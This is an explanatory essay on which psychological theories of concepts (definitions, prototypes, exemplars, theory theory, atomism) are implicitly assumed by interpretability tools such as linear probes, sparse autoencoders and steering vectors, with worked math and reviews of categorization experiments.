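# Which psychological theory of concepts do interpretability methods assume?

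## Theories of concepts and the tools that look for concepts in models

A concept is whatever a mind uses to treat different things as the same kind of thing. Someone with the concept of a bird can recognize both a robin and a penguin as birds, though they don't look much alike, and expect both to lay eggs. The category is the set of things in the world that the concept applies to, in this case the birds themselves. Psychologists and philosophers broadly agree that people rely on concepts to sort things, draw inferences, remember and learn, but they have disagreed for about fifty years about what a concept is made of.

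More recently, interpretability researchers have also taken up the word "concept". They study what neural networks learn and why the networks behave as they do, and much of their work consists of looking inside language models for the concepts those models use. They have built several tools for this. Looking for concepts requires some idea of what a concept is, and researchers can unintentionally build a psychological theory of concepts into a tool through how they train, run and grade it.

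### What a concept might be

The oldest theory, known as the classical theory, holds that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, break the standard example, "bachelor", into three components: is not married, is male, and is an adult. For "bird", the mind might store something like "animal, has feathers, has a beak, lays eggs". A person who meets a new creature checks these conditions one by one. If any fails, the creature is not a bird, and if all hold, it is as much a bird as any other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) points out, much of the theory's appeal is that the same set of components explains how people acquire a concept (they assemble the components), how they apply it (they check for the components) and what it refers to (whatever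 has them all).

The definitions are hard to find. *Psychological representations of concepts* (Hampton, 1997) describes Hampton's earlier study of eight everyday categories, such as fruit, fish and furniture. One group of people listed attributes, a second judged which items had them, and a third judged which items belonged to each category. For most of the categories, no set of required attributes separated the members from the non-members. People had listed attributes that were too general ("living") or that held for many members but not all, as "flies" does for birds. People also judge apples to be better examples of fruit than plums, and they are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. A definition of fruit is compatible with these differences but gives no reason to expect them.

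Prototype theory predicts that some members of a category are better examples of it than others. In this theory, the mind stores a summary of what members tend to be like. Birds, for example, tend to be small, have feathers, wings and a beak, fly, and sing. A new creature counts as a bird if it is similar enough to the summary. A penguin counts because it has feathers and a beak, but it is a poor example because it doesn't fly or sing. Psychologists use the term typicality for how good an example something is.

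The evidence that made the theory famous came from Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*. They took the title from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had observed that games, like members of a family, have overlapping similarities but no single feature common to all. Psychologists may have misread him. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Categorization*, his point was that people impose a definition to suit their purposes when they use a category, not that resemblance decides what belongs. Rosch and Mervis took twenty items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. They scored each attribute by how many of the category's twenty items had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes.

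Four of the categories had exactly one attribute that all twenty members shared, and the other two had none. Even the shared attributes were often useless as definitions, since "you eat it" is true of fruit but also of many other things. An item's total score did track how typical other people had rated it, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought people feel so sure that a definition must exist because they think of typical members, such as cars and trucks for vehicles, which do share many attributes. Rosch later argued that categories take this shape because they should yield the most information for the least mental effort, which they do if they follow the way attributes already cluster in the world.

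Rosch and Mervis said that they had described the structure of categories and had not modelled the mental processes behind them. Their work therefore leaves open a rival account, exemplar theory, in which people store no summary of a concept, only memories of individual examples. The concept of a bird would consist of remembered birds, such as a robin on a fence, pigeons at a station and a penguin at a zoo. A person classifies a new creature by its overall resemblance to these birds and to remembered members of other categories, such as bats. A typical bird resembles many remembered birds, so the same typicality results follow.

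A 1988 study by Medin and Shoben, which Hampton recounts, favours exemplar theory in particular. People rated metal spoons as more typical of "spoon" but wooden spoons as more typical of "large spoon". It is hard to see how adjusting a summary of spoons for size would change the typical material from metal to wood, but people who recall the large spoons they have handled would readily think of wooden ones. Hampton accepts that reading, though he suspects that many such effects come from people learning subtypes (teaspoons, cooking spoons) rather than storing individual examples. He also complains that exemplar theorists rarely settle what counts as one exemplar, such as whether it is each spoon or each occasion on which someone sees a spoon.

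Prototype and exemplar theories both base classification on likeness. The theory theory, which Murphy and Medin introduced in 1985, holds that a concept gets its content from beliefs about causes and explanations. People know that birds have wings and that birds fly, but they also know that birds use their wings to fly, which a list of attributes leaves out. On this view, people classify a creature by asking which concept best explains its attributes. Lance Rips tested this with a story about a birdlike creature, the "sorp", that lived on a radioactive waste dump, lost its feathers and grew four extra legs until it looked like an insect. His participants agreed that it now resembled an insect more than a bird, but they were still more likely to class it as a bird. Hampton reanalyzed Rips's data and found that the change in appearance had also affected how people classified the creature, so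 likeness still played a part. Philosophers object that if beliefs about birds fix the concept, then a child and an ornithologist have different concepts, and it becomes unclear how they could ever disagree about birds.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor avoided this problem by arguing that most concepts have no internal structure. *The Concept Concept* (2000), a review of Fodor's book on the subject, describes this position, called informational atomism. On this view, BIRD is a mental symbol, and it is about birds because of a lawful connection between birds and the symbol. A person may also know that birds have feathers, remember robins and have a theory of flight, but none of this is part of the concept. Atomism allows any process to connect birds to the symbol, so it has no distinctive account of how people classify a new creature.

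Part of the case for atomism comes from proper names. Many people know nothing of Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Saul Kripke asked what would follow if someone else had proved it and Gödel had stolen the work. The name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, so the description people associate with the name cannot fix its reference. Atomists extend the point to concepts in general. Another argument for atomism is that prototypes do not seem to combine in the way the parts of a thought should. For example, the typical pet fish is brightly coloured, but the typical pet and the typical fish are not.

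The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the structure of concepts unsettled. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a general drift towards accepting that prototypes, exemplars and theoretical beliefs all play a part, on different occasions and even for the same subject. Edouard Machery and others conclude that the word "concept" covers several kinds of thing rather than one. The Open Encyclopedia also recommends distinguishing the representation that refers to birds from the body of information a person draws on when thinking about them. This distinction matters for interpretability because a tool might locate the representation in a model but reveal very little about the associated information.

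### Activations, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called an activation. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

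Psychologists have used such spaces too. Some describe a prototype as a list of attributes. Others describe it as a central point in a space of similarity, with the concept as the region around it. Hampton warns that the two descriptions are not equivalent, and that the spatial one severely limits what a concept can contain.

A single neuron (one of the network's computing units) often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, because the network represents far more concepts than it has neurons (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). Since a single number in the list therefore often doesn't stand for one thing, researchers look for patterns across many numbers at once, most often directions in the space.

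A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect texts in which a concept is present and texts in which it is absent, run both through the model, and fit a weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Probes came into wide use between 2016 and 2019, mostly to study grammar, such as whether a layer carried information about parts of speech. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, that finding information in an activation supports only limited conclusions, since a model may carry information that it never uses.

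A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. After training, researchers collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a person, or more often another language model, what the passages have in common. The answer, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s", becomes the latent's name. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying the method to models with billions of parameters.

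Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. They find a direction associated with a concept, often by comparing activations on texts that do and do not express it, and add that direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, they might add a direction for honesty in the hope of getting more honest answers. The same vector can be used both to detect a concept and to change behaviour. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) describes a line of work in which researchers identify the direction that predicts a target such as bias or truthfulness, or that interferes with the network's behaviour.

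### What interpretability papers mean by "concept"

Most papers that use these tools give "concept" only a one-sentence definition, and the definitions differ on whether a concept is something in a person's mind, a part of the model, or a description of what the model has learned. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a concept as "a coherent unit of meaning that a human recognizes". *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library, defines concepts as interpretable pieces of computation that the model itself uses and that people name afterwards. Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as the human-readable description of a pattern the model has learned.

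Other definitions are more mathematical. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) treats a concept as a hidden variable behind the text with a fixed set of values, each a distinct attribute that a person could name, such as past or present tense. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the phrase "unit of knowledge" and defines a concept as a mapping from inputs to fixed classes. Its example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, where "the number of empty targets" assigns every board to one, two, three or four. This definition suits Sokoban, but applied to "bird" it puts penguins and robins in the same class without recording that penguins are less typical birds.

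Using a fixed set of options means treating membership in a concept as all or nothing. The classical theory, which treats concepts as definitions, is compatible with this, but so are other theories. A prototype with a strict cut-off, for example, also puts every creature either in or out.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) adopts a deliberately undemanding account of what it takes for a network to possess a concept. The account ties concepts to abilities and doesn't require consciousness or mental states. Räz distinguishes between grasping a concept's extension and possessing its meaning. The extension of "cat" is the collection of cats, and a network's grasp of it is evident in patterns of activation that go with cats. The meaning of "cat" includes inferences, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur, and a network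 must represent some of these inferences to possess the meaning.

Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn some of these relations, but he mainly objects that researchers' methods rely on examples, which do not determine a meaning. Researchers either supply examples to tell their tools which concept to look for, or look at examples to recognize a concept. The network may have learned to detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. If the pictures contain only ordinary aeroplanes, researchers can't tell which of the two the network has learned.

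Räz sets a low standard for having a concept, but it still requires more than sorting. Hampton observes that water sorts temperatures into those above and below freezing, yet nobody thinks it has a concept of its freezing point. We can infer little from sorting behaviour alone about what produces it. When studying people, an experimenter can ask them, and can assume that their minds work roughly like the experimenter's own. That assumption is much less safe for a neural network.

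Claims about human concepts and claims about a model's concepts need separate evidence. Psychologists have tested claims such as "people treat penguins as poorer examples of birds than robins" by asking people. Models learn from human writing, so it would not be surprising if a model treated penguins the same way. But a model could also have learned that people call robins typical without using typicality to categorize anything itself.

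There are positive reasons to expect models' concepts to differ from human ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that networks often solve problems using concepts that are not obvious to humans. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go and found strategies that human experts did not recognize. The same work adds that human concepts vary between cultures and languages, so there may be no single human concept for a model's concept to match.

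Which theory fits may also depend on the model. Hampton describes a small network with a hidden layer between input and output. If the layer has many units, the network can in effect memorize every item, which makes it an exemplar model. With a single hidden unit, it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is a simple prototype model.

A search can also miss structure that is there. Laurence and Margolis distinguish two ways for a concept to have parts. The parts may be literally inside it, so that nobody can think "bird" without also thinking "animal", or the concept may only dispose its owner to infer one from the other when the need arises. Suppose a researcher finds the direction for "bird" in a model but no trace of "animal" in the activation. This shows that the model's concept lacks that part only if a concept's parts are literally inside it. On the other view, the link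 may show up only when the model has to draw the inference. *From Found to Designed* (2026) states that what sparse autoencoders recover from models falls "far short of human concepts", which it describes as structured, hierarchical and compositional. The models may lack such concepts, or sparse autoencoders may be unable to recover them.

### Where a method can assume a theory

Researchers who never mention psychology can still build a theory of concepts into a method. One place to look for it is the labels. If every sentence about a penguin gets the same "yes" as every sentence about a robin, the training data make being a bird all or nothing. Sparse autoencoders train without labels, but the names that people attach afterwards have a similar effect. Another place to look is the rule for deciding that the concept is present, which could be a total that passes a threshold, closeness to a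 stored example or something else.

The last place where a method can assume a theory of concepts is its standard of success. Feldhus and Kopf describe a widely used test of neuron descriptions in which a second language model uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token. In the original study, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better. Perhaps most neurons respond to no single concept, but the test also favours concepts that a short phrase can express. A concept that consisted of a few hundred remembered cases would score badly even if the network had stored them faithfully.

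The three places need not agree with one another, or with what the researchers believe they are doing. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Unusually, they name the theory behind their definition of a concept, which is prototype theory. To get labels, they defined each concept as a set of attributes, then had one copy of a language model write sentences that fit the definition and another write sentences that did not. A third copy, prompted with the same definition, relabelled each sentence by marking the concept as present or absent. The team refined this copy's instructions until it matched more than 90 per cent of at least 360 labels by human annotators, who followed the same definition. In one pair, a man who aims to reach a million followers this year counts as ambition, and a woman who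 needs her followers to see something does not. A reader might detect a little ambition in her too, but the labels don't record degrees.

The probe then produces a number between 0 and 1 and reports the concept as present above 0.5. Abdelwahab and colleagues judge it by how often it agrees with the labels. Of the labels, the decision rule and the standard of success, only the decision rule looks much like prototype theory, since it weighs many things together and checks whether the total is high enough. The labels are closer to the classical theory, though not decisively, because an annotator who accepted any sentence with enough of the listed attributes would be using a prototype, whatever the instructions called it. The standard of success doesn't measure whether the probe ranks an obvious case of ambition above a faint one. That may be sensible for a monitor that only has to raise a flag,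 but high accuracy on such a test wouldn't show whether the model held a definition of ambition, a prototype or a store of remembered cases.

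## Linear probes as prototype and boundary classifiers

### From labelled sentences to a score

To train a linear probe, researchers need one activation per labelled sentence, but a model computes one for every token at every layer. They choose a layer and keep either the last token's activation, which can carry information about the whole sentence, or the average of all the tokens' activations. In Llama-3-8B, each sentence then becomes a labelled point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

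The probe has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, and usually one extra number called an offset. To score a new sentence, researchers multiply each number in its activation by the corresponding weight, add up the products and add the offset. A total above zero means yes. Many probes also apply the logistic function, which maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. It maps zero to 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 is the same test.

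All linear probes classify in this way, but researchers choose the weights by different methods. Two common ones correspond to quite different ideas of what a concept is.

### A classifier with two prototypes

The simplest method is to take averages. Call the average activation of the examples p and the average activation of the non-examples n, and give a new activation h the label of whichever average is nearer. In the terms of prototype theory, p is the prototype of the concept and n is the prototype of everything else. The answer is yes when the squared distance from h to p is the smaller of the two:

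|h − p|² < |h − n|²

Multiplying out both sides gives:

|h|² − 2p·h + |p|² < |h|² − 2n·h + |n|²

Here p·h means "multiply the matching numbers and add up the products". The term |h|² is on both sides, so it cancels, and the rest rearranges to:

(p − n)·h − ½(|p|² − |n|²) > 0

This is a linear probe. Its weights are p − n, which is the difference-of-means vector, and everything after the minus sign is the offset. So a difference-of-means probe with this offset is a prototype classifier, and it has two prototypes. (Researchers sometimes pick a different offset, which makes the probe favour one prototype over the other.)

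Without the cancelled term, the score does not fall as an item moves past the prototype. Suppose activations had only two numbers, x and y, and that the examples of "bird" averaged (2, 0) while the non-examples averaged (0, 0). The formula gives a score of 2x − 2. An item at the bird prototype scores 2, and an item at (6, 0), four units past it, scores 10. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.99995, so the probe gives the higher probability to the item that is less like the average bird. An item at (2, 5) scores 2, the same as the prototype, although it is five units away.

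The score is half the difference between an item's squared distances to the two prototypes. The item at (6, 0) has a squared distance of 16 to the birds and 36 to the non-birds, so its score is 10. It scores high because it is very far from the non-birds. If the researcher had kept the same birds but picked non-birds that averaged (4, 0), the score would have been 6 − 2x. The bird prototype would still have scored 2, but the item at (6, 0) would have scored −6 and no longer counted as a bird. A probe score therefore measures contrast with the negatives and is a poor measure of closeness to the centre of the concept.

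With a single prototype and a cut-off on similarity, the birds in the two-number example would fill a circle around (2, 0), which a linear probe cannot reproduce because its boundary is straight. The item at (6, 0) would fall outside the circle if the radius were below four.

Rosch and Mervis could add up attributes without this problem because each attribute, such as having wings, was either present or absent. When every attribute is 0 or 1, each number equals its own square, so the squared distance to a prototype is a weighted sum, and the item with the best total is also the one nearest the prototype. Activation values have no upper limit, so the item with the best total may not be the nearest.

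### A boundary without prototypes

Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts the weights repeatedly instead of using averages. At each step, the training software computes the probability that each sentence is an example of the concept, then changes the weights slightly to bring these probabilities closer to the labels. Sentences whose probabilities already match their labels cause almost no change, so the difficult sentences near the boundary largely determine its position.

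A one-dimensional case shows how nearest-mean classification and logistic regression differ. Suppose three examples lie at 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and three non-examples lie close to 0, so that the two groups average 2 and 0. Both methods can put the boundary near 1. Now move the example at 3 to 30. The average of the examples rises to 11, the nearest-mean boundary moves to 5.5, and the two examples at 1.5 are now on the wrong side. The logistic regression boundary can stay where it was, because the example that moved was already on the correct side.

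Logistic regression learns only a boundary, so its weights don't record where the examples are centred or how widely they spread. If both groups form round, bell-shaped clouds of the same size, the best boundary is the one that assigns each example to the group with the nearest mean, but real activations may not be distributed this way.

Researchers nevertheless often treat the boundary as identifying the concept. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained probes on an image classifier to tell snakes from random pictures of other things. They took the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the direction of "snake", and successful separation as evidence that the network had learned the concept. When they allowed the probe only a few non-zero weights, almost all of the training images that ranked highest or lowest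 in influence had a honeycomb texture resembling snake scales. This fits the idea that a probe measures contrast, since scales help distinguish snakes from random photographs but would probably be much less useful for distinguishing snakes from lizards.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference of means and a set of probe weights are also different kinds of mathematical object. The difference of means is a displacement between two points in activation space, while the probe weights are a readout that turns a point into a number. Multiplying every value of x by ten turns a displacement of 2 into 20, but a weight must shrink to a tenth of its size to give the same reading. Software stores both as lists of 4,096 numbers, so they are easy to treat as interchangeable. Yao and colleagues show that converting one into the other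 requires a choice of geometry, meaning a way of measuring lengths and angles.

The nearest-mean rule needs such a choice from the start, because "nearer" depends on the units. With averages at (2, 1) and (0, 0), an item at (0, 3) is nearer to the first. Halving all the y values makes the same item nearer to the second. Psychologists who use prototypes make this choice explicitly when they decide how much each attribute should count towards similarity. A researcher who computes a difference of means and applies the nearest-mean rule uses the network's own scale by default.

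### Definitions behind the labels

Both methods depend on the labels, and yes/no labels introduce the assumptions of the classical theory. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their work is a useful case because they cited prototype theory and documented every step.

They wrote their definitions much as a philosopher in the classical tradition would. They drafted a definition, had a language model generate sentences without showing it the draft, and labelled the sentences using both the draft and their own intuition. They then added any attribute they noticed they had relied on that was missing from the draft, and removed attributes that seemed not to matter. They stopped after two or three rounds. They ended up defining envy as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and either wants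 or feels a need for.

The language model wrote the training data in pairs of an example and a non-example, both imitating the grammar of a template taken from 30,000 short passages in old books. The instructions for the non-examples ruled out anything relevant to the concept, even its opposite. The probe for ambition was therefore trained mostly to distinguish ambition from unrelated matters, such as scrolling through old photographs, and rarely from laziness or contentment. The team also deleted pairs that contained giveaway words, such as "ambitious" or "aspire".

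To check the language model's labels, four people labelled 397 passages for ambition and 500 for envy, with "borderline" as a third option. Their agreement was substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for both concepts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team dropped the passages without a secure majority, which left 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. On these, the model's labels matched the human ones 98 per cent of the time for ambition and 93 per cent for envy. A single annotator labelled the passages for the other two concepts, and the model matched 92 per cent of those labels.

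Dropping doubtful cases is a sensible way to check a labeller, but it leaves out the passages for which a yes/no answer is hardest to defend. The model had no borderline option when it labelled the rest of the data.

The labeller nevertheless seems to have accepted partial matches, as someone using a prototype would, although the yes/no labels didn't record how partial each match was. The definition of democracy mentions power vested in the people, equal rights, the rule of law and accountable leaders. One passage that counted as an example describes a council member whose authority comes "from the people's trust", and another suggests letting an online community decide something. Neither mentions equal rights or the rule of law, so both would fail if the definition were a list of necessary conditions.

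The team used probes that learn a boundary and tested them on seven open models from three families. The table gives the percentage of test passages that the probes classified correctly from the last token's activation at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. For the smaller probes, the team first compressed the activations to 20 or 80 numbers.

| Concept | Labelled passages | 20 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
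|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 74 | 80 | 91 |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 61 | 79 | 90 |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 72 | 80 | 96 |
| Envy | 15,350 | 74 | 87 | 95 |

The small probes were meant to address a standard worry that a probe with many weights may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has already computed. It is somewhat reassuring that 80 weights are enough to achieve most of the accuracy. The other control is weaker. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels or scrambled inputs, tested them on the real test passages, and saw accuracy drop to about 50 per cent. But a probe that has only seen random labels has no information about the real ones, so it would score about 50 per cent however much it could learn. The team accepts that some of the accuracy may still come from the probes themselves.

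Probes on activations from before the first layer give more direct evidence about the kind of concept found. At this stage, each token's activation depends only on the token itself. A probe on the last token's activation did no better than chance, as expected, but a probe on the average over all tokens reached 87 per cent for ambition. Because the probe is linear, this is equivalent to giving every word a fixed ambition score and taking the mean. Rosch and Mervis did something similar with attributes instead of words. The result suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to predict most of the labels for short passages, even without the obvious words.

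Word-counting failed on longer texts. The team generated 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present only in the two sentences that joined the three paragraphs. The average over all the tokens so far barely changed at those sentences. The output of the probe on the latest token, averaged over the stories, rose above 0.5 in the joining sentences and fell below 0.5 elsewhere. The team describes the concept as "waxing and waning". Because the labels don't record degrees of ambition, the height of such a curve shows only how far an activation lies from the boundary, not how much ambition is in the text.

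### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often justify linear probes by appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features (including attributes, concepts and relations) as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. The phrase first appeared in cognitive science in 1976, for the idea that people place numbers along an imaginary line. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularized the modern version in 2022, and 447 new papers used the phrase in 2025.

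The modern version could mean that networks represent all the features they use as directions, or only some of them. Lee and colleagues call these the strong and weak hypotheses. The strong hypothesis already has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone faced with a counterexample can reply that it is not one of the features represented as directions.

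The days of the week also show why a working probe doesn't establish that a model represents a concept as a direction. When the days lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, or the weekend from the weekdays, so probes for "Wednesday" and "weekend" could succeed. No straight line in that plane could separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

Another version, from Kiho Park and colleagues, concerns pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". It claims that the differences between the activations of such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that these three claims are connected, but only for a model's last layer. Experimenters mostly find that probes and interventions work best in the middle layers, and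 nobody has explained why. The scheme also fits some concepts poorly, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", which has no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen".

Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One is that a concept is a fixed displacement, another is that a readout can recover it, and another is that an activation is a sum of directions, which is the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others.

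Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim that a model represents a concept linearly in a form that an experiment could refute. The claim must specify a model, a place in it, a set of inputs, a concept with its correct labels, and a tolerance for error. The concept is linearly represented at that place if a linear probe with some weights and offset keeps the average error within the tolerance. Testing whether the model uses that representation to produce its output requires a separate experiment, in which researchers change the representation and observe the output.

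On this definition, Abdelwahab and colleagues showed that layer 15 of Llama-3-8B linearly represents ambition, as their labeller understood it, over their generated passages, at a tolerance of 9 per cent. They did not test whether the model uses this representation. The result leaves the psychological theory open because it requires only that one flat boundary separate most of the examples from most of the non-examples. The network could tell them apart with a definition, a prototype or a set of memories.

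### Whether people need a flat boundary

A linear probe can only find categories that a flat boundary separates. Psychologists call two categories linearly separable when comparing a weighted sum of attributes to a single threshold classifies every member correctly, and they have tested whether human concepts have the same limit. If people classify by adding up evidence from separate attributes, as the simpler prototype models assume, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn than other categories, which they might not learn at all.

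Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) ran the classic test in *Linear separability in classification learning*. They needed to vary separability without making one pair of categories more coherent than the other, so in their last two experiments they matched the pairs on the average number of attributes that items shared within and between categories. In the fourth experiment, students sorted photographs of faces that varied in hair colour, hair length and smile. Across all four experiments, they found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on how people classify.

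The finding counted against prototype models, but it rested on little data. The fourth experiment had 16 people per group, and only 11 of the 32 mastered the task. The group with the non-separable categories got 65 per cent right, about what someone would have scored by looking at only one attribute. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) list these weaknesses in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, and they repeated the experiment with 270 students, longer training and simple shapes that varied in size, shading and form. The following table shows one assignment of shapes to categories that their design allowed.

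| | Separable | Not separable |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | small black square, small white triangle, large white square | small black square, small white triangle, large black square |
| Beta | large black square, small black triangle, large white triangle | large white square, small black triangle, large white triangle |

The two versions differ only in which categories the large white square and the large black square belong to. In the separable version, a student can classify a shape by counting how many of the attributes "large", "black" and "triangle" it has, because Alpha shapes have one and Beta shapes have two. No such count works for the other version, even with unequal weights. Its Alpha shapes include the small white triangle and the large black square, which together have one of each size, shade and form. The small black triangle and the large white square, both Beta, also have one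 of each. Any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same combined total, so it cannot put both Alpha shapes on one side of a threshold and both Beta shapes on the other. In this version, the nearest-mean rule classifies four of the six shapes correctly but gets both small triangles wrong.

Students did better on the non-separable categories, averaging 81 per cent correct during training and 92 per cent in a later test, compared with 75 and 84 per cent on the separable ones. In that test, only 18 of the 126 students with non-separable categories misclassified any of the shapes that a nearest-mean rule gets wrong. Levering and colleagues also found that a computer model of prototype learning could not reproduce the advantage for non-separable categories at any setting they tried, while a model that stores examples could.

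The results from students who learned the separable categories are equally hard to reconcile with a linear classifier. These students had never seen the small white square, which has none of the three counted attributes, or the large black triangle, which has all three. A linear probe trained on the same six shapes would classify these two with the highest confidence, since they lie farthest from its boundary. The students sorted them at chance, with 54 per cent following the expected pattern. Even those who had made no errors on the studied shapes did so, which means they had learned a separable category without learning a weighted sum. Levering and colleagues note that exemplar and rule-based accounts don't predict this either.

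Critics of this line of research have long objected that people can simply memorize a set as small as six shapes. In *Straight talk about linear separability*, Smith, Murray and Minda (1997) argued that earlier studies had mostly used small, poorly differentiated categories. They repeated some of those studies with more distinct categories and more examples, and concluded that prototypes and linear separability may have a stronger influence under those conditions. Later researchers disagree about how to classify their result. In *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, Rosedahl and Ashby (2022) list it among the studies that found linearly separable and nonseparable categories equally hard, but add that people did poorly on the exceptional items, possibly because they were using a linear strategy.

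Rosedahl and Ashby think that much of the conflict comes from the materials. When items have a few all-or-nothing attributes, people can look for a verbal rule, and difficulty depends on the length of the shortest rule. By their count, the non-separable categories in the experiment with shapes had a rule of length 5 and the separable ones a rule of length 8. That could explain the students' advantage on the non-separable categories without stored examples. Earlier studies in which non-separable categories were harder used attributes that vary continuously, but did not match the categories in other respects.

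For their own experiment, they used striped discs that varied continuously in the width and angle of the stripes, so that no simple verbal rule would work. They trained 120 students for 600 trials each. One group learned categories separated by a straight boundary and another learned categories separated by a curved one, with the same width of gap between the categories. The two groups were almost equally accurate. A third group also had a straight boundary, but its categories were longer, stretched parallel to the boundary. This group made more errors, 32 per cent against 23 per cent for the shorter version. A linear rule would work equally well for the short and long categories, so something other than the boundary made the difference.

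The researchers matched the straight and curved categories using their own measure of difficulty, which compares similarity within and between categories. They lengthened the curved categories so that the measure predicted equal difficulty for both kinds. The experiment therefore shows that separability has no effect once similarity is held constant, but it doesn't show that curved boundaries are generally as easy to learn as straight ones. In another study they review, William Wattenmaker and colleagues made either kind of category the easier one by changing the instructions and context.

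Together, these experiments make it unlikely that human concepts must be linearly separable in the attributes an experimenter would list. It is less clear whether people mildly prefer separable categories when the categories are large and distinct.

### The reply from learned spaces

A defender of linear probes could reply that the experiments concern size, shading and form, whereas a probe reads activations. A network computes these from its input in many non-linear steps, which can make categories separable that weren't separable before. For example, suppose a network computes one further number for each shape, which is 1 for black squares and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that a shape's score is twice this number, minus one if the shape is large and minus one if it is black. In the non-separable version, every Alpha shape then scores 0 or 1 and every Beta shape scores −1, so a flat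 boundary can separate them in a space with one more dimension.

Networks do seem to compute such numbers. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes trained to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. The colour of a stone follows from its owner and whose turn it is, so the model had the information for both distinctions, but it represented only the second in a form that a linear probe could read accurately.

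The reply is correct within limits, and it means that the human experiments can't show that linear probes must miss human concepts. But the Othello result shows that the distinctions a network learns to make separable need not be the ones a researcher has in mind. If the researchers had tested only for black and white, they might have concluded that the model had no clear linear representation of the board. For a concept such as envy, there may be no equally neat reformulation to try.

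A more basic difficulty is that the reply places the interesting part of the concept outside the probe. In the example with the shapes, the number for black squares supplies what a weighted sum could not compute, and the probe only reads that number. The number could come from a definition (black and square), from similarity to a typical black square, or from a match with remembered black squares, and the probe's accuracy would be the same in each case. Separation by itself is also easy in a large space. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points, even a random one, as long as the points have no special alignment. Only success on new items counts as evidence, and only for the kind of item tested.

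In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied how far such success extends in 46 vision models, using ten families of concepts. For number, they used pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres, and tested whether the step from two to three pointed in the same direction in each kind of picture. Within a single kind, they found a consistent direction in every model. Between kinds, the direction carried over better than chance in only 47 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for the change from dry to wet and 82 per cent for ancient to modern. Models trained on images with captions did better than models trained only to assign class labels.

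So a learned space can make "three" readable among fingers and again among digits without having one direction for three. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity, and note that separating a concept's classes doesn't guarantee a consistent direction for it. They studied images, and a consistent direction may be more likely in language, since the word "three" can appear next to both fingers and digits. The four probes for Llama-3-8B don't settle this, because Abdelwahab and colleagues generated passages in eleven settings, including sport, politics and music, but drew the training and test passages from the same mixture. To find out whether ambition in sport and ambition in politics share a boundary, they would have to train a probe without one of those settings and then test it on that setting.

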